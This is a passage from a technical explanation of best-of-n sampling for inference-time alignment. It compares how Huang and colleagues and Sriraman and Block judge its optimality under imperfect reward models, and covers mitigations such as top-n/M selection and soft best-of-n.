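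With a pass/fail verifier, min(n, 1/p) replaces n in that argument. In the opening example, the verifier is wrong on 4.5% of the reference model's answers, so it is wrong on at most 0.045/0.145, or 31%, of the returned answers, however large n is.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-8,192 on GSM8K with a small Phi-3 model. Selection lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the weakest of four reward models and raised it by 13.1% with the strongest. They also proposed a method that penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does, and proved that its guarantee does not get worse as n grows. This method raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weakest reward model and 12.4% with the strongest, so its main advantage over best-of-n was avoiding the loss with the weakest reward model.

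They concluded that best-of-n is not optimal in general, even with the best choice of n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much this matters in practice. Block is an author of both papers. Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate instead of average true reward, and the reward model's error by how often it misjudges which of two answers is better. With these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

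The two papers disagree mostly about whether to measure average reward or win rate. Huang and colleagues use examples in which a small set of answers has a large effect on the average reward, while a win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one as the same loss. Win rate suits tasks where people can only say which answer they prefer, but average reward is better when rare answers could do serious harm. For true rewards of 0 or 1, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find best-of-n close to optimal if n is well chosen.

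Both papers also agree that too large an n does harm. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers and returning a random one from the top n/M, for a fixed M. No answer then becomes more than about M times as likely as under the starting model, however large n is. Aminian and colleagues found that soft best-of-n also reduces over-selection, especially with a poor reward model.

When M = 1/p, the ideal version of the top-M rule is the filtered model, because the top fraction p of answers are exactly the ones that pass. A user with an unreliable graded score can therefore get the same protection by choosing a threshold and treating every answer above it as a pass, though this ignores any real differences in quality above the threshold.
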